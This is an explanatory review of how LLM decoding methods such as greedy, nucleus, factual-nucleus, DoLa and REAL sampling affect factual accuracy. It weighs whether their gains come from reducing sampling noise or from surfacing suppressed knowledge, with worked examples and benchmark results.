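# Do factuality gains from decoding come from less sampling noise or from surfacing suppressed knowledge?

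## What are the two explanations, and how do they differ?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule, the decoding method, picks one. Engineers can change the decoding method without retraining the model. Some changes make the text more factual, meaning that more of its claims match a reference such as Wikipedia, and researchers have offered two explanations. One is that the usual rules draw tokens at random and so introduce errors that a less random rule avoids. The other is that the model encodes facts that its ordinary output would not state, and that a better rule brings them out.

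### From a prefix to a token

The model turns each token of the prefix (all the text so far) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. This calculation is deterministic, so any randomness comes from the decoding method. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes decoding methods as the bridge between a next-token predictor and a text generator.

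Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so two runs on the same prompt give the same text. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about three draws out of ten. Temperature, written T, reshapes the distribution before the draw by dividing every logit u by T:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(u_v/T)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w/T)}$$

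A temperature below 1 widens the probability gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows it. As the temperature T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the top token, so T = 0 means greedy decoding.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts off the unlikely tokens instead. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to add up to one, and draws from that set. With p = 0.9, a token with probability 0.95 is the only candidate, while a flatter distribution may leave hundreds. A small p reduces the method to greedy decoding, as *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) points out.

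Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to improve the quality of generated prose, not its factual accuracy. With GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, methods that search for high-probability text produced repetitive loops, and unrestricted sampling produced incoherent text. They attributed the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have too much probability.

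Neither temperature nor top-p changes how the candidate tokens rank by probability. Temperature divides all logits by the same positive number, so the largest stays the largest, and top-p removes the least likely tokens without reordering the rest.

### Noise and suppression

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) give the sampling-noise explanation. They blame the "uniform randomness" of top-p sampling, meaning that it picks tokens at random at every step, whether the next token is a connective or a birth year. In their example, one unlucky draw changes the year in "Barack Obama was born in 1961" to 1962. This can happen even when the model gives 1961 a clearly higher probability, whereas greedy decoding would then choose 1961 every time. The same reasoning led them to factual-nucleus sampling, which shrinks p as a sentence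 proceeds. In their tests of a 530-billion-parameter model, 33.3% of the names in text from top-p sampling with p = 0.9 did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, compared with 20.9% under greedy decoding.

A fifth of the names are still unsupported, and random sampling can't explain them. Under greedy decoding, the model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of its actual author, Nicholas Sparks. The model may never have learned who wrote the book, or it may have encoded the fact but still ranked Forman higher.

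The suppressed-knowledge explanation concerns this last case. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a decoding method that compares the next-token distributions from an early layer and the last layer, and favours tokens whose probability grew between them. Its example compares Seattle with Olympia, the capital of Washington State. Seattle has much the same high probability in every layer, presumably because it is the kind of word that fits, while Olympia gains probability in the higher layers. Subtracting the early log-probabilities from the late ones therefore raises Olympia relative to Seattle. Chuang and colleagues describe this as surfacing factual knowledge embedded in the model. That description fits only if Olympia still trails Seattle in the last layer, because otherwise greedy decoding would output Olympia without help from the early layer.

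The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents both explanations, that top-p sampling loses accuracy through randomness and that DoLa draws on what different layers contribute. Both could hold, for different questions. Removing sampling noise can reliably recover only answers that were already the most probable, whereas surfacing suppressed knowledge has to change which answer is most probable.

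### Two questions, worked through

In a hypothetical example, two questions each have three possible answers, all single tokens. In question A, the correct answer has probability 0.5 and the wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.2. In question B, the correct answer has probability 0.3 and the wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.2. The table gives the chance of a correct answer under four rules.

| Rule | Question A | Question B | Average |
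|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, T = 1 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 44.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.7 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Switching from sampling at T = 1 to greedy decoding raises the average by ten points. An evaluator who looked only at the average would report a gain in factuality, even though the model went from getting question B right three times in ten to getting it wrong every time.

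Question B also improves in the top-p row. With p = 0.7, the rule drops the least likely wrong answer, and rescaling divides its probability between the other two answers. A less random rule can therefore make an outranked correct answer slightly more likely. It cannot move that answer ahead of the wrong one ranked above it, and the gain disappears once p is small enough to leave a single candidate.

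A contrastive rule, which scores each token by how much more probable it is under a stronger distribution than under a weaker one, can move a lower-ranked answer to the top, which temperature and top-p cannot do. Suppose that in question B an early layer gives the correct answer 0.1 and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.3. The ratios of late to early probability are 3 for the correct answer and 0.83 and 0.67 for the others, so the rule picks the correct answer. Suppose also that in question A the early layer already gives the correct answer 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.2 each. The ratios are then 0.83 for the correct answer and 1.5 and 1 for the others, so the rule picks a wrong answer where greedy decoding would have picked the correct one. Average accuracy is again 50%. Evidence of surfacing therefore has to come from comparing the questions that only the new rule gets right with those that only greedy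 decoding gets right.

Real models show the same kind of gap between sampling and greedy decoding. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, greedy decoding answered 21.2% correctly, while an answer picked at random from 1,000 samples at T = 1 was correct 13.3% of the time. The eight-point difference is a net figure, because greedy decoding gains more on questions like A than it loses on questions like B.

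The amount of sampling noise that decoding can remove depends on how widely a model spreads its probabilities. Shi and colleagues measured this spread as entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. On news text, average entropy was 2.37 for Meta's Llama-2-7B and 0.52 for its chat version, which was trained further to follow instructions. They also found that the choice of decoding method generally mattered less for the chat version. Removing noise may therefore account for more of the gain measured on older base models than it would on a chat model given the same change in decoding method.

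### Three states of a correct answer

In the example, the correct answer is either the most probable one (question A) or less probable than another answer (question B). The example leaves out correct answers that sampling almost never produces, even though the model's internal activations indicate that they are correct. Gekhman and colleagues looked for such answers with a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations, and report some that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

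One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The fuller answer "Volvo Buses" never came up in the samples, yet the probe ranked it first. Greedy decoding answers "BMW", and lowering the temperature only makes "BMW" more likely. A contrastive method might not help either. DoLa has a plausibility cutoff, which in the experiments of Chuang and colleagues discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. If the first token of "Volvo" is about as improbable as the whole answer, the cutoff removes it before any contrast is applied. With such a cutoff, a method can surface only answers that are modestly less probable than the top one.

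An outranked correct answer counts as suppressed knowledge only if there is some further sign that the model encodes the fact, such as a probe's ranking or a correct answer to a different prompt. In the same study, the 1,000 samples contained at least one correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, more than twice the share that greedy decoding got right, but Gekhman and colleagues caution that some of these may be guesses. An answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each draw has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 draws, and a model that spreads its probability over many plausible names will occasionally produce the right one.

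When answers span several tokens, greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer, because the most probable first token may not begin it. Suppose "New" has probability 0.4 and splits evenly between "New York" and "New Orleans", while "Boston" has 0.35. Greedy decoding picks "New" and ends with an answer of probability 0.2. If "Boston" is correct, the error comes from the greedy search, not from a random draw or from the model ranking a wrong answer higher. The effect seems to be small for short answers. When Gekhman and colleagues chose the sampled answer with the highest total probability, accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding.

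### A third possibility

A factuality score can also rise because the new decoding rule changes how often the model refuses, how much it repeats itself, or whether it keeps to the expected format. These changes can occur even if the rule doesn't reduce sampling noise or change the ranking of facts.

Refusals give the clearest case. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, counts replies such as "I have no comment" as truthful. Chuang and colleagues ran it on LLaMA-33B, a Meta model from 2023, using contrastive decoding with a smaller model as the weaker distribution. The share of truthful replies rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but refusals also rose, from 38.1% to 62.7%, and the share of replies that were both truthful and informative rose only from 31.7% to 36.7%. With DoLa, refusals fell to 8.2% and the truthful share fell to 56.4%, while the share both truthful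 and informative rose to 49.1%. DoLa's result is better for a user who wants answers, but it does not show that correct answers overtook wrong ones, because a model that stops refusing may give an answer that was already more probable than any other answer.

Repetition makes the figures for greedy decoding harder to interpret. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the 530-billion-parameter model scored 15.9% on their measure of repetition under greedy decoding and 0.1% under top-p sampling. One greedy continuation states an American Cancer Society estimate of lung cancer cases and then repeats the sentence until the text ends. Such repetitive text introduces few new names, which makes greedy decoding look more accurate than it is if later sentences tend to contain more errors than the first.

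Format can also lower a score. Shi and colleagues found that DoLa failed to end its answers properly on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. On that model, DoLa scored 36.4 on FActScore, which measures the percentage of individual claims in a text that can be verified, while greedy decoding scored 44.7. The drop is not good evidence of lost knowledge.

### Why the choice matters

Researchers often judge what a model knows by closed-book question answering, in which it must answer without documents or search. If a decoding gain comes from removing noise, greedy decoding on the unmodified model would have produced the same correct answers, so the gain is no evidence of hidden facts. If it comes from surfacing suppressed knowledge, ordinary scores understate what the model encodes, and a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing. Wang and colleagues observe that models often answer the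 same question correctly in some trials and wrongly in others, and they ask how decoding might steer towards the correct path. Questions A and B both fit that observation, but only B needs steering.

The remedies also differ, since a missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, while a fact that is present but hard to reach calls for better methods of access. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model encodes a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had it either complete the text or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them reversed so that the original answer became part of the question. Google's Gemini-3-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts,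 but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third.

These recall failures look like suppressed knowledge, though some could be sampling noise. Calderon and colleagues drew eight responses per question at T = 1 and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. By that standard, a model with question A's probabilities would usually fail, even though greedy decoding would answer correctly every time. They report that their findings hold under other thresholds, which makes it less likely that noise explains most of the gap. Greedy decoding on the same questions would show how many failures remain without sampling noise.

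## How does factual-nucleus sampling work, and does it beat greedy decoding?

Lee and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022) introduced factual-nucleus sampling to keep randomness where it adds variety and reduce it where it adds errors. In their tests, it produced far more varied text than greedy decoding and came close to its accuracy, but did not clearly exceed it. The sampling-noise explanation predicts this result, because a method that only removes randomness should improve accuracy only to about the level of greedy decoding, which has no randomness.

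### How the nucleus shrinks

Ordinary top-p sampling uses one value of p throughout. Factual-nucleus sampling recomputes it for every token. For the t-th token of a sentence, the value is

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here p is the starting value, λ is a decay factor between 0 and 1, and ω is a floor. Multiplying by λ at every step narrows the choice of tokens as the sentence goes on. When the model generates a full stop, t resets to 1 and p_t returns to p, so the next sentence starts with a wider choice again. The floor keeps p_t from shrinking so far that decoding becomes greedy at the end of every long sentence.

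Factual-nucleus sampling is based on the hypothesis that randomness does more harm later in a sentence than at its start. Lee and colleagues argue that almost any grammatical opening is safe, but that only a few words will keep the sentence true as it continues. In their example, "Samuel Witwer's father is" makes no claim yet, and the sentence becomes false when the model adds "a Lutheran minister".

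The table shows p_t for their main setting, which starts at p = 0.9, and for a version with faster decay and no floor.

| Token in the sentence | λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3 | λ = 0.5, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.007 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.001 |
| 12 and later | 0.300 | below 0.001 |

If the top token has a probability of at least p_t, it is the only candidate and the step is greedy. Under the main setting, from the 12th token of a sentence onwards, the model samples at random only when every token's probability is below 0.3. In the two-question example above, the top answer to each question had a probability of 0.5, so the main setting would give the greedy answer to both if it came at the seventh token or later, where p_t is 0.478 or lower.

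With λ = 0.5 and no floor, the method is nearly greedy after a few tokens. At token 5, it can choose randomly only if every token in the vocabulary has a probability below 0.056, which is rare. Without the reset at each full stop, the rest of the text is greedy too.

### How FactualityPrompts scores a text

To test the method, Lee and colleagues built FactualityPrompts, a benchmark of 16,000 short prompts from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators paraphrased or altered sentences from Wikipedia. Half the prompts are true, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath", and half are false, such as "Modern Family is solely a Dutch television sitcom". The model continues each prompt, and a filter discards output with nothing to check, such as questions, first-person statements and sentences without a name.

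The benchmark measures factuality in two ways. Named-entity error is the percentage of names in the output (people, places, dates and so on) that do not appear in the Wikipedia article linked to the prompt. The entailment ratio is the percentage of outputs that follow from the most similar sentences in Wikipedia, according to a separate language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Entailment ratios are low for every method because an output does not count as factual if those sentences neither support nor contradict it.

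Named-entity error does not measure whether a sentence relates its names correctly. Given a true prompt about the film *What's Eating Gilbert Grape*, the 530-billion-parameter model under greedy decoding wrote that "the film was shot in the town of Endora, Iowa". This is false, because Endora is the fictional town where the story is set. But an article that mentions the setting would contain both names, so the measure would not count an error. It also counts a true statement as an error if its names are missing from the linked article.

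Lee and colleagues compared both measures with human judgements of 200 outputs. Entailment correlated at 0.81 with the labels of one expert annotator, who was also an author of the paper, and named-entity error correlated at −0.77 (negative because more errors mean less factual text). When they combined those labels with two crowdworkers' labels by majority vote, the correlations fell to 0.47 and −0.46. The measures are therefore good enough to compare methods over thousands of prompts, but small differences between methods deserve little weight.

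Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *REAL Sampling*, a preprint on their own decoding method, that the benchmark's code checks the factuality of only the first sentence generated after the prompt. Errors in later sentences therefore affect neither measure.

### The comparison with greedy decoding

Lee and colleagues ran most of their decoding experiments on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows that model's results on true prompts. Diversity is the number of distinct four-token sequences across ten outputs for the same prompt, relative to the length of those outputs. Repetition is how often outputs end in a loop.

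| Decoding method | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.5, ω = 0.2 | 39.3% | 12.8% | 0.38 | 16.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

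Switching from top-p to greedy decoding lowers named-entity error by 12.5 points. Factual-nucleus sampling in its main setting (λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3) lowers it by 10.3 points, about four fifths as much. On entailment, it closes about 70% of the gap between top-p and greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues write that they had anticipated accuracy "similar to greedy decoding".

The most accurate factual-nucleus setting has an error 0.6 points lower than greedy decoding, but this difference is probably due to chance. On false prompts its error is slightly higher (45.2% versus 45.0%), and on entailment it does worse than greedy decoding for both kinds of prompt.

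The ablations, in which Lee and colleagues removed parts of the method, give a rough idea of how large chance differences are. They ran the decay with and without the reset, which has no effect until the model generates a full stop. If the code scores only the first sentence, both versions generate the scored text in the same way, except when an abbreviation contains a full stop. Their named-entity errors still differ, at 41.1% and 41.5% with λ = 0.9 and at 39.9% and 39.3% with λ = 0.5, so two equally accurate methods can differ by 0.6 points.

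Lee and colleagues claim that factual-nucleus sampling offers a better trade-off between accuracy and variety. Its main setting has eleven times the diversity of greedy decoding and less than a quarter of the repetition. But greedy decoding could hardly do well on this measure of diversity, because every greedy run gives the same output, as Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) note in the instructions for the benchmark's code. Ten identical copies can contain at most a tenth as many distinct sequences as ten completely different texts, so greedy decoding cannot score much above 0.1 however varied each text is. The repetition score is more informative for a user who wants only one answer.

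Top-p sampling with a smaller p is harder to beat, because it also trades variety for accuracy. Lee and colleagues tried values of p from 0.9 down to 0.3 and found that factual-nucleus sampling had lower named-entity error at the same level of diversity or repetition. Scoring only the first sentence may exaggerate this advantage. The reset allows more randomness at the start of each later sentence, which raises diversity and reduces loops over the whole text, but any errors it introduces there go unscored. With λ = 0.5 and no floor, adding the reset raised diversity from 0.08 to 0.34 and cut repetition from 33.1% to 17.8%, with no measured loss of accuracy, though the scoring could not have detected one.

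### How much error sampling adds

Lee and colleagues compared top-p and greedy decoding on five models trained on the same text. The table gives each model's named-entity errors on true prompts under both methods, the difference between the two, and the repetition score for greedy decoding.

| Parameters | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Greedy | Difference (points) | Greedy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 15.1 | 59.1% |
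| 357 million | 56.7% | 43.0% | 13.7 | 45.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 12.6 | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 12.5 | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 12.5 | 15.9% |

From 1.3 billion parameters upwards, top-p sampling's error stays about 12.5 points above greedy decoding's, while greedy decoding's error falls by almost half. Greedy decoding therefore removes a larger share of the top-p error in the largest model (37%) than in the 1.3-billion-parameter model (about 24%). As a first estimate for the largest model, sampling adds 12.5 points of error, and 20.9 points would remain without it. Lee and colleagues did not report factual-nucleus results for this model without further training, so the figures for it compare only top-p and greedy decoding.

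Lee and colleagues examined the errors that remained in the largest model's greedy output. Some were mix-ups between similar names, such as those of the American novelists Nicholas Sparks and Gayle Forman. Others were fabrications, such as the claim about Samuel Witwer's father. Lee and colleagues attribute both kinds to wrong associations between names that appear in similar contexts in different parts of the training text. Such an association would put a false name at the top of the ranking, where greedy decoding picks it every time.

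One weakness of the 12.5-point estimate is that, in open-ended writing, the decoding method affects what the model writes about as well as how accurately it writes. After a prompt about KFC, greedy decoding continued with the fact that Yum! Brands owns the company, along with Pizza Hut and Taco Bell, while top-p sampling produced a passage about KFC's supposed refusal to accept mobile payments. Greedy decoding may make fewer errors partly because it keeps to well-known facts, which the model is more likely to get right. Some of the difference would then come from the change of subject rather than from random draws that missed a correct answer. Greedy decoding also beat random samples in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, which avoided this problem by using fixed questions.

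### Repetition in greedy text

The loops in greedy text raise a further doubt about its low error rate, because a text that repeats one claim has fewer chances to be wrong. In two examples, the 530-billion-parameter model's output was true but added nothing to the prompt. After "San Francisco is the location of a bridge", it wrote "The bridge is located in San Francisco" over and over, and after "Cara Delevingne had a role in a film", it repeated the prompt.

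Much of this objection does not apply because the code scores only the first sentence, so a repetition loop that begins later cannot lower the named-entity error. Chang and colleagues also found a similar overall trend when they scored three sentences instead of one for the methods they compared.

Repetition can still affect the result when the first sentence copies the prompt, because a copy of a true prompt is also true. The false prompts provide a check, since copying one produces a false sentence. For the largest model in the study by Lee and colleagues, greedy decoding raised the entailment ratio from 11.8% to 31.9% on true prompts and from 7.3% to 19.9% on false ones, a factor of about 2.7 in both cases. If copying explained most of the improvement, the increase on false prompts should be much smaller.

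The comparison across model sizes also suggests that repetition explains only a small part of greedy decoding's advantage on this benchmark. From 1.3 billion to 530 billion parameters, repetition under greedy decoding falls from 33.1% to 15.9%, but the accuracy gap between greedy and top-p decoding hardly changes. If repetition produced most of the gap, the gap should have shrunk too, unless some other effect of size offset the change. Repetition is still a good reason not to use greedy decoding for long passages with models like these.

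### Going below the greedy level

Lee and colleagues got named-entity error clearly below that of greedy decoding only by training the model further. They trained it on Wikipedia with the article's title in front of every sentence. A sentence such as "He was the first African-American president of the United States" doesn't identify the person when it is separated from the rest of the article. Adding "Barack Obama" in front makes the fact complete. They also tried ignoring the model's prediction errors in the first half of each sentence, so that training concentrated on the second half, where they expected the facts to be.

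The table shows the effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using true prompts and the main factual-nucleus setting.

| Further training | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 10.1% |
| Plain Wikipedia text | 42.7% | 7.1% |
| Wikipedia with titles | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia with titles, second half of each sentence only | 23.6% | 17.4% |

The model trained with titles had a named-entity error of 34.4% even with ordinary top-p sampling at p = 0.9, while the original model had an error of 39.9% under greedy decoding. Changing what the model had learned therefore reduced this error more than removing all randomness from its output did.

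The results for the largest model are more mixed. After training with titles and the second-half objective, it produced fewer unsupported names with factual-nucleus sampling than the original model did with greedy decoding (a named-entity error of 14.5% versus 20.9%). But fewer of its outputs followed from the retrieved Wikipedia sentences (an entailment ratio of 25.5% versus 31.9%).

These experiments do not settle whether the original model lacked the facts or failed to express them. Training again on plain Wikipedia text, which contained the same facts, brought no improvement. The titles may have taught the model which facts belong to which person, or they may have made it easier to use associations it had already learned. Either change would alter which name the model ranks first after the same text, which no setting of λ or ω can do.

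### Later tests

The most recent test of factual-nucleus sampling appears to be the journal version of *REAL Sampling*, in which Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared 13 existing decoding methods with their own on FactualityPrompts, mainly using Pythia 6.9B, an open model from 2023. They ran factual-nucleus sampling with the settings that Lee and colleagues had recommended (p = 0.9, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3). It did better than top-p only at low diversity, a narrower advantage than Lee and colleagues had found. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, because the two studies used different models and measured diversity differently.

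REAL sampling also adjusts p from token to token, but it uses an estimate of the model's ignorance instead of the position in the sentence. Chang and colleagues measured how uncertain Pythia models of seven sizes were about each next token. They then trained a small model to predict how much uncertainty would remain if the model were infinitely large. A film has only a few credited screenwriters, so uncertainty about the next name should shrink as models grow, and a model that is still uncertain probably doesn't know the answer. Many words can begin a new sentence, so uncertainty there is harmless. The method lowers p where the model is more uncertain than the estimate says it should be:

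$$p_t = \exp\left(-\frac{H_{\text{model}} - H_{\infty}}{T}\right)$$

Here H_model is the predicted entropy of the model in use, H_∞ is the predicted entropy of an infinitely large model, and T is a constant that sets how cautious the method is (not the sampling temperature). When the two entropies are equal, p_t is 1 and the method excludes no tokens.

REAL sampling was more accurate than top-p at every level of diversity, but people noticed less of a difference. On 100 true prompts, crowdworkers rated REAL's output as more factual than top-p output (with p = 0.6) in 26% of cases and less factual in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This part of the study did not include greedy decoding or factual-nucleus sampling.

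In the preprint, Chang and colleagues report that REAL sampling was sometimes slightly more factual than greedy decoding, which surprised them. The method never changes the ranking of tokens, but removing noise can still beat greedy decoding in open-ended text, because a different opening can lead the model to a different subject, on which its most probable claims happen to be correct. A small win on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of suppressed knowledge. Chang and colleagues also beat greedy decoding by combining REAL sampling with contrastive decoding, which can change the ranking. That result fits either explanation, because the combination changes both the subject and the order of the candidates.

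No published test of factual-nucleus sampling appears to use a model released in 2025 or 2026. The other models that Chang and colleagues used, OPT and OpenLLaMA2, date from 2022 and 2023. Newer decoding papers tend to use other baselines. For example, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) uses Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to compare its method with ordinary decoding, DoLa and three other techniques, but not with factual-nucleus sampling.

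Factual-nucleus sampling would probably make less difference to a chat model with the concentrated next-token distributions that Shi and colleagues measured. When the top token has a probability above 0.9, greedy decoding, factual-nucleus sampling and top-p sampling with p = 0.9 all choose it.

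## Is randomness more harmful late in a sentence?

Factual-nucleus sampling is based on the hypothesis that a random choice does more damage late in a sentence than at its start. The false claim that Samuel Witwer's father is "a Lutheran minister" illustrates this hypothesis.

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021), which deals with text about a given input such as an image, offers a way to state the risk. Let F(c) be the set of tokens that would be false after the context c. The chance that a random draw produces a falsehood at that step is the total probability of those tokens:

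$$P(\text{false} \mid c) = \sum_{v \in F(c)} p(v \mid c)$$

This expression does not include position, so position matters only if the model tends to put more probability on false tokens late in a sentence. Even then, randomness adds errors only where the top token is true, as in question A of the earlier example.

The Witwer sentence is an odd illustration because greedy decoding produced it. It shows that a false claim can come at the end of a sentence, but not that late randomness is harmful.

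### Position or content

English sentences often begin with a familiar subject and end with new information, so position may only be a proxy for where names, dates and numbers fall. A model could put the same name early or late, answering a question about who wrote a novel with "Nicholas Sparks wrote it" or "The novel was written by Nicholas Sparks". Suppose "Nicholas" is the top token with probability 0.6 in both places. In the main factual-nucleus setting, p is 0.9 at the first token and 0.53 at the sixth, so the method draws the name at random in the first answer and picks it greedily in the second, although the fact and the model's confidence are the same.

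Errors do occur at the first word. In *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 Meta model, who formulated the laws of motion. When they sampled at a fixed high temperature, one of their three example answers was "Galileo Galilei formulated the laws of motion".

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) also suggests that the risk depends on content. It measures how well a model's uncertainty separates false tokens from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was close to 0.8 for the first token of a false passage and barely above 0.5 for the tokens after it. The median false passage was six to eight tokens long. The risk therefore seems greatest at the start of the false passage, wherever that falls in the sentence. Narrowing the choice on the next few tokens may only help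 the model finish an error it has already begun, such as a wrong name.

The risk of error shows no clear pattern with distance from the start of the whole output either. *NoLan* (2026) estimates this risk at each token position when a model describes an image. The risk rose overall, which fits earlier findings that such models rely less on the image as their text grows. It did not rise consistently, possibly because many tokens name no object. In text-only models, by contrast, Chang and colleagues found that the risk predicted by their REAL sampling method fell gradually as the preceding text grew longer. To prevent this, they gave their predictor only the last 40 tokens.

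### What the diversity comparison leaves open

Lee and colleagues' main evidence for their hypothesis is that factual-nucleus sampling made fewer errors than top-p sampling with a constant p at the same level of diversity. The hypothesis predicts this result, but so does a simpler account in which randomness is equally harmful throughout a sentence.

Suppose a random draw is equally likely to cause an error at every position in a ten-token sentence. Changing the first token can change all ten tokens, while changing the last token changes only one. A method that makes its random draws early therefore needs fewer of them to reach a given level of diversity, and makes fewer errors. It would beat constant top-p even though late draws were no more harmful than early ones.

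A direct test would randomise one stretch of a sentence, decode the rest greedily, and compare the errors when the random stretch comes early or late. Both conditions need the same amount of randomness. Using the same p would not achieve this, because the number of tokens it admits varies with the context. The experimenter could instead replace one greedy token per sentence with another that has about half its probability.

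The test also has to separate position from content, so it needs to replace both names and connectives, early and late in the sentence. A late replacement should do more harm than an early one of the same kind if position itself matters, and equal harm if only content does. Pairs of sentences like the two about Nicholas Sparks would hold the fact constant.

Lee and colleagues did not test a schedule that starts with a low p and raises it as the sentence proceeds. Every schedule they report either keeps p constant or lowers it.

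### One random word per sentence

An earlier study, *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues, 2019), comes closer. Its method, delayed beam search, samples the first L tokens of each sentence and completes the sentence with beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and extends those with the highest total probability. With a single partial text, beam search is the same as greedy decoding. The best setting sampled only the first token, from the 100 most probable candidates.

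A 1.4-billion-parameter model generated text from 1,000 prompts, each consisting of the title and first sentence of a popular Wikipedia page. An automatic fact-checker labelled each of the first five generated sentences as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or neither. Human annotators did the same for 200 of the prompts. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of sentences labelled supported out of those labelled supported or refuted, with repeated claims counted once. Variety is the average number of distinct four-token sequences per text. Top-k sampling draws each token from the k most probable tokens, and k is two here.

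| Method | Variety | Accuracy, automatic | Accuracy, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 143.5 | 69.4% | 41.2% |
| Greedy | 67.4 | 77.2% | 41.8% |
| Beam search | 59.5 | 81.6% | 65.1% |
| Delayed beam search | 112.1 | 77.6% | 50.7% |

The human figures deserve more weight, because the automatic checker recognised only about 6% of refuted sentences.

In tests on a smaller model, adding one random token per sentence to beam search raised the number of distinct sentences out of five from 2.2 to 4.2. The early diversity gained from so little randomness complicates the comparison by Lee and colleagues.

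Delayed beam search is also more accurate than top-k sampling, as the late-position hypothesis predicts, but the gain may come from the beam search rather than the reduced randomness. Greedy decoding removes the randomness without adding a search, and according to the human annotators it was less than one point more accurate than top-k.

Human-judged accuracy is 14 points lower with the single random token than with pure beam search. The two methods used different beam sizes (15 and 6), which may explain some of the drop. A change of subject may explain more of it. On the smaller model, with the beam size fixed at 6, the random token reduced a measure of word overlap with the source article from 510 to 400. Text that stays close to a popular article is more likely to pass a fact-checker that relies on Wikipedia. Either way, the result does not support the view that randomness at the start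 of a sentence is safe.

Massarelli and colleagues also varied L. As they sampled more of each sentence, the number of distinct supported sentences fell towards the level of top-k sampling. Raising L extends the randomness to later positions but also adds more of it, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two does the harm. They suggested that a random choice may do most damage at particular points in the content, such as inside a name.

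### Using uncertainty instead of position

If randomness is risky mainly at names and dates, a decoding method could try to detect them directly. The simplest signal is entropy, the spread of the next-token distribution, but it supports two opposite rules.

One decoding rule picks the most likely token when entropy is low and samples when entropy is high. This prevents rare sampling errors at steps where one token is much more likely than the rest, and it reduces variety only slightly. Chang and colleagues tested a simplified version of such a rule, called entropy-aware decoding, and found that it beat top-p sampling when they tuned both for high diversity. However, the rule still samples when several names have similar probabilities, so it can pick a wrong one.

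The other rule narrows the choice of next token when entropy is high. This helps with uncertain names but also restricts the start of a sentence, where uncertainty is harmless. In Chang and colleagues' ablations, this rule did much worse than REAL sampling.

REAL sampling avoids the problem by lowering p only where the model should be more certain than it is. Results got worse, especially at low diversity, when the method did not use its estimate for an infinitely large model. Chang and colleagues expect their small predictor to learn that uncertainty is normal at the start of a clause but suspicious where a specific name should come next. In one of their examples, the predicted risk is high at "New", the first token of a name. So the predictor may have learned a version of the late-position rule that allows exceptions.

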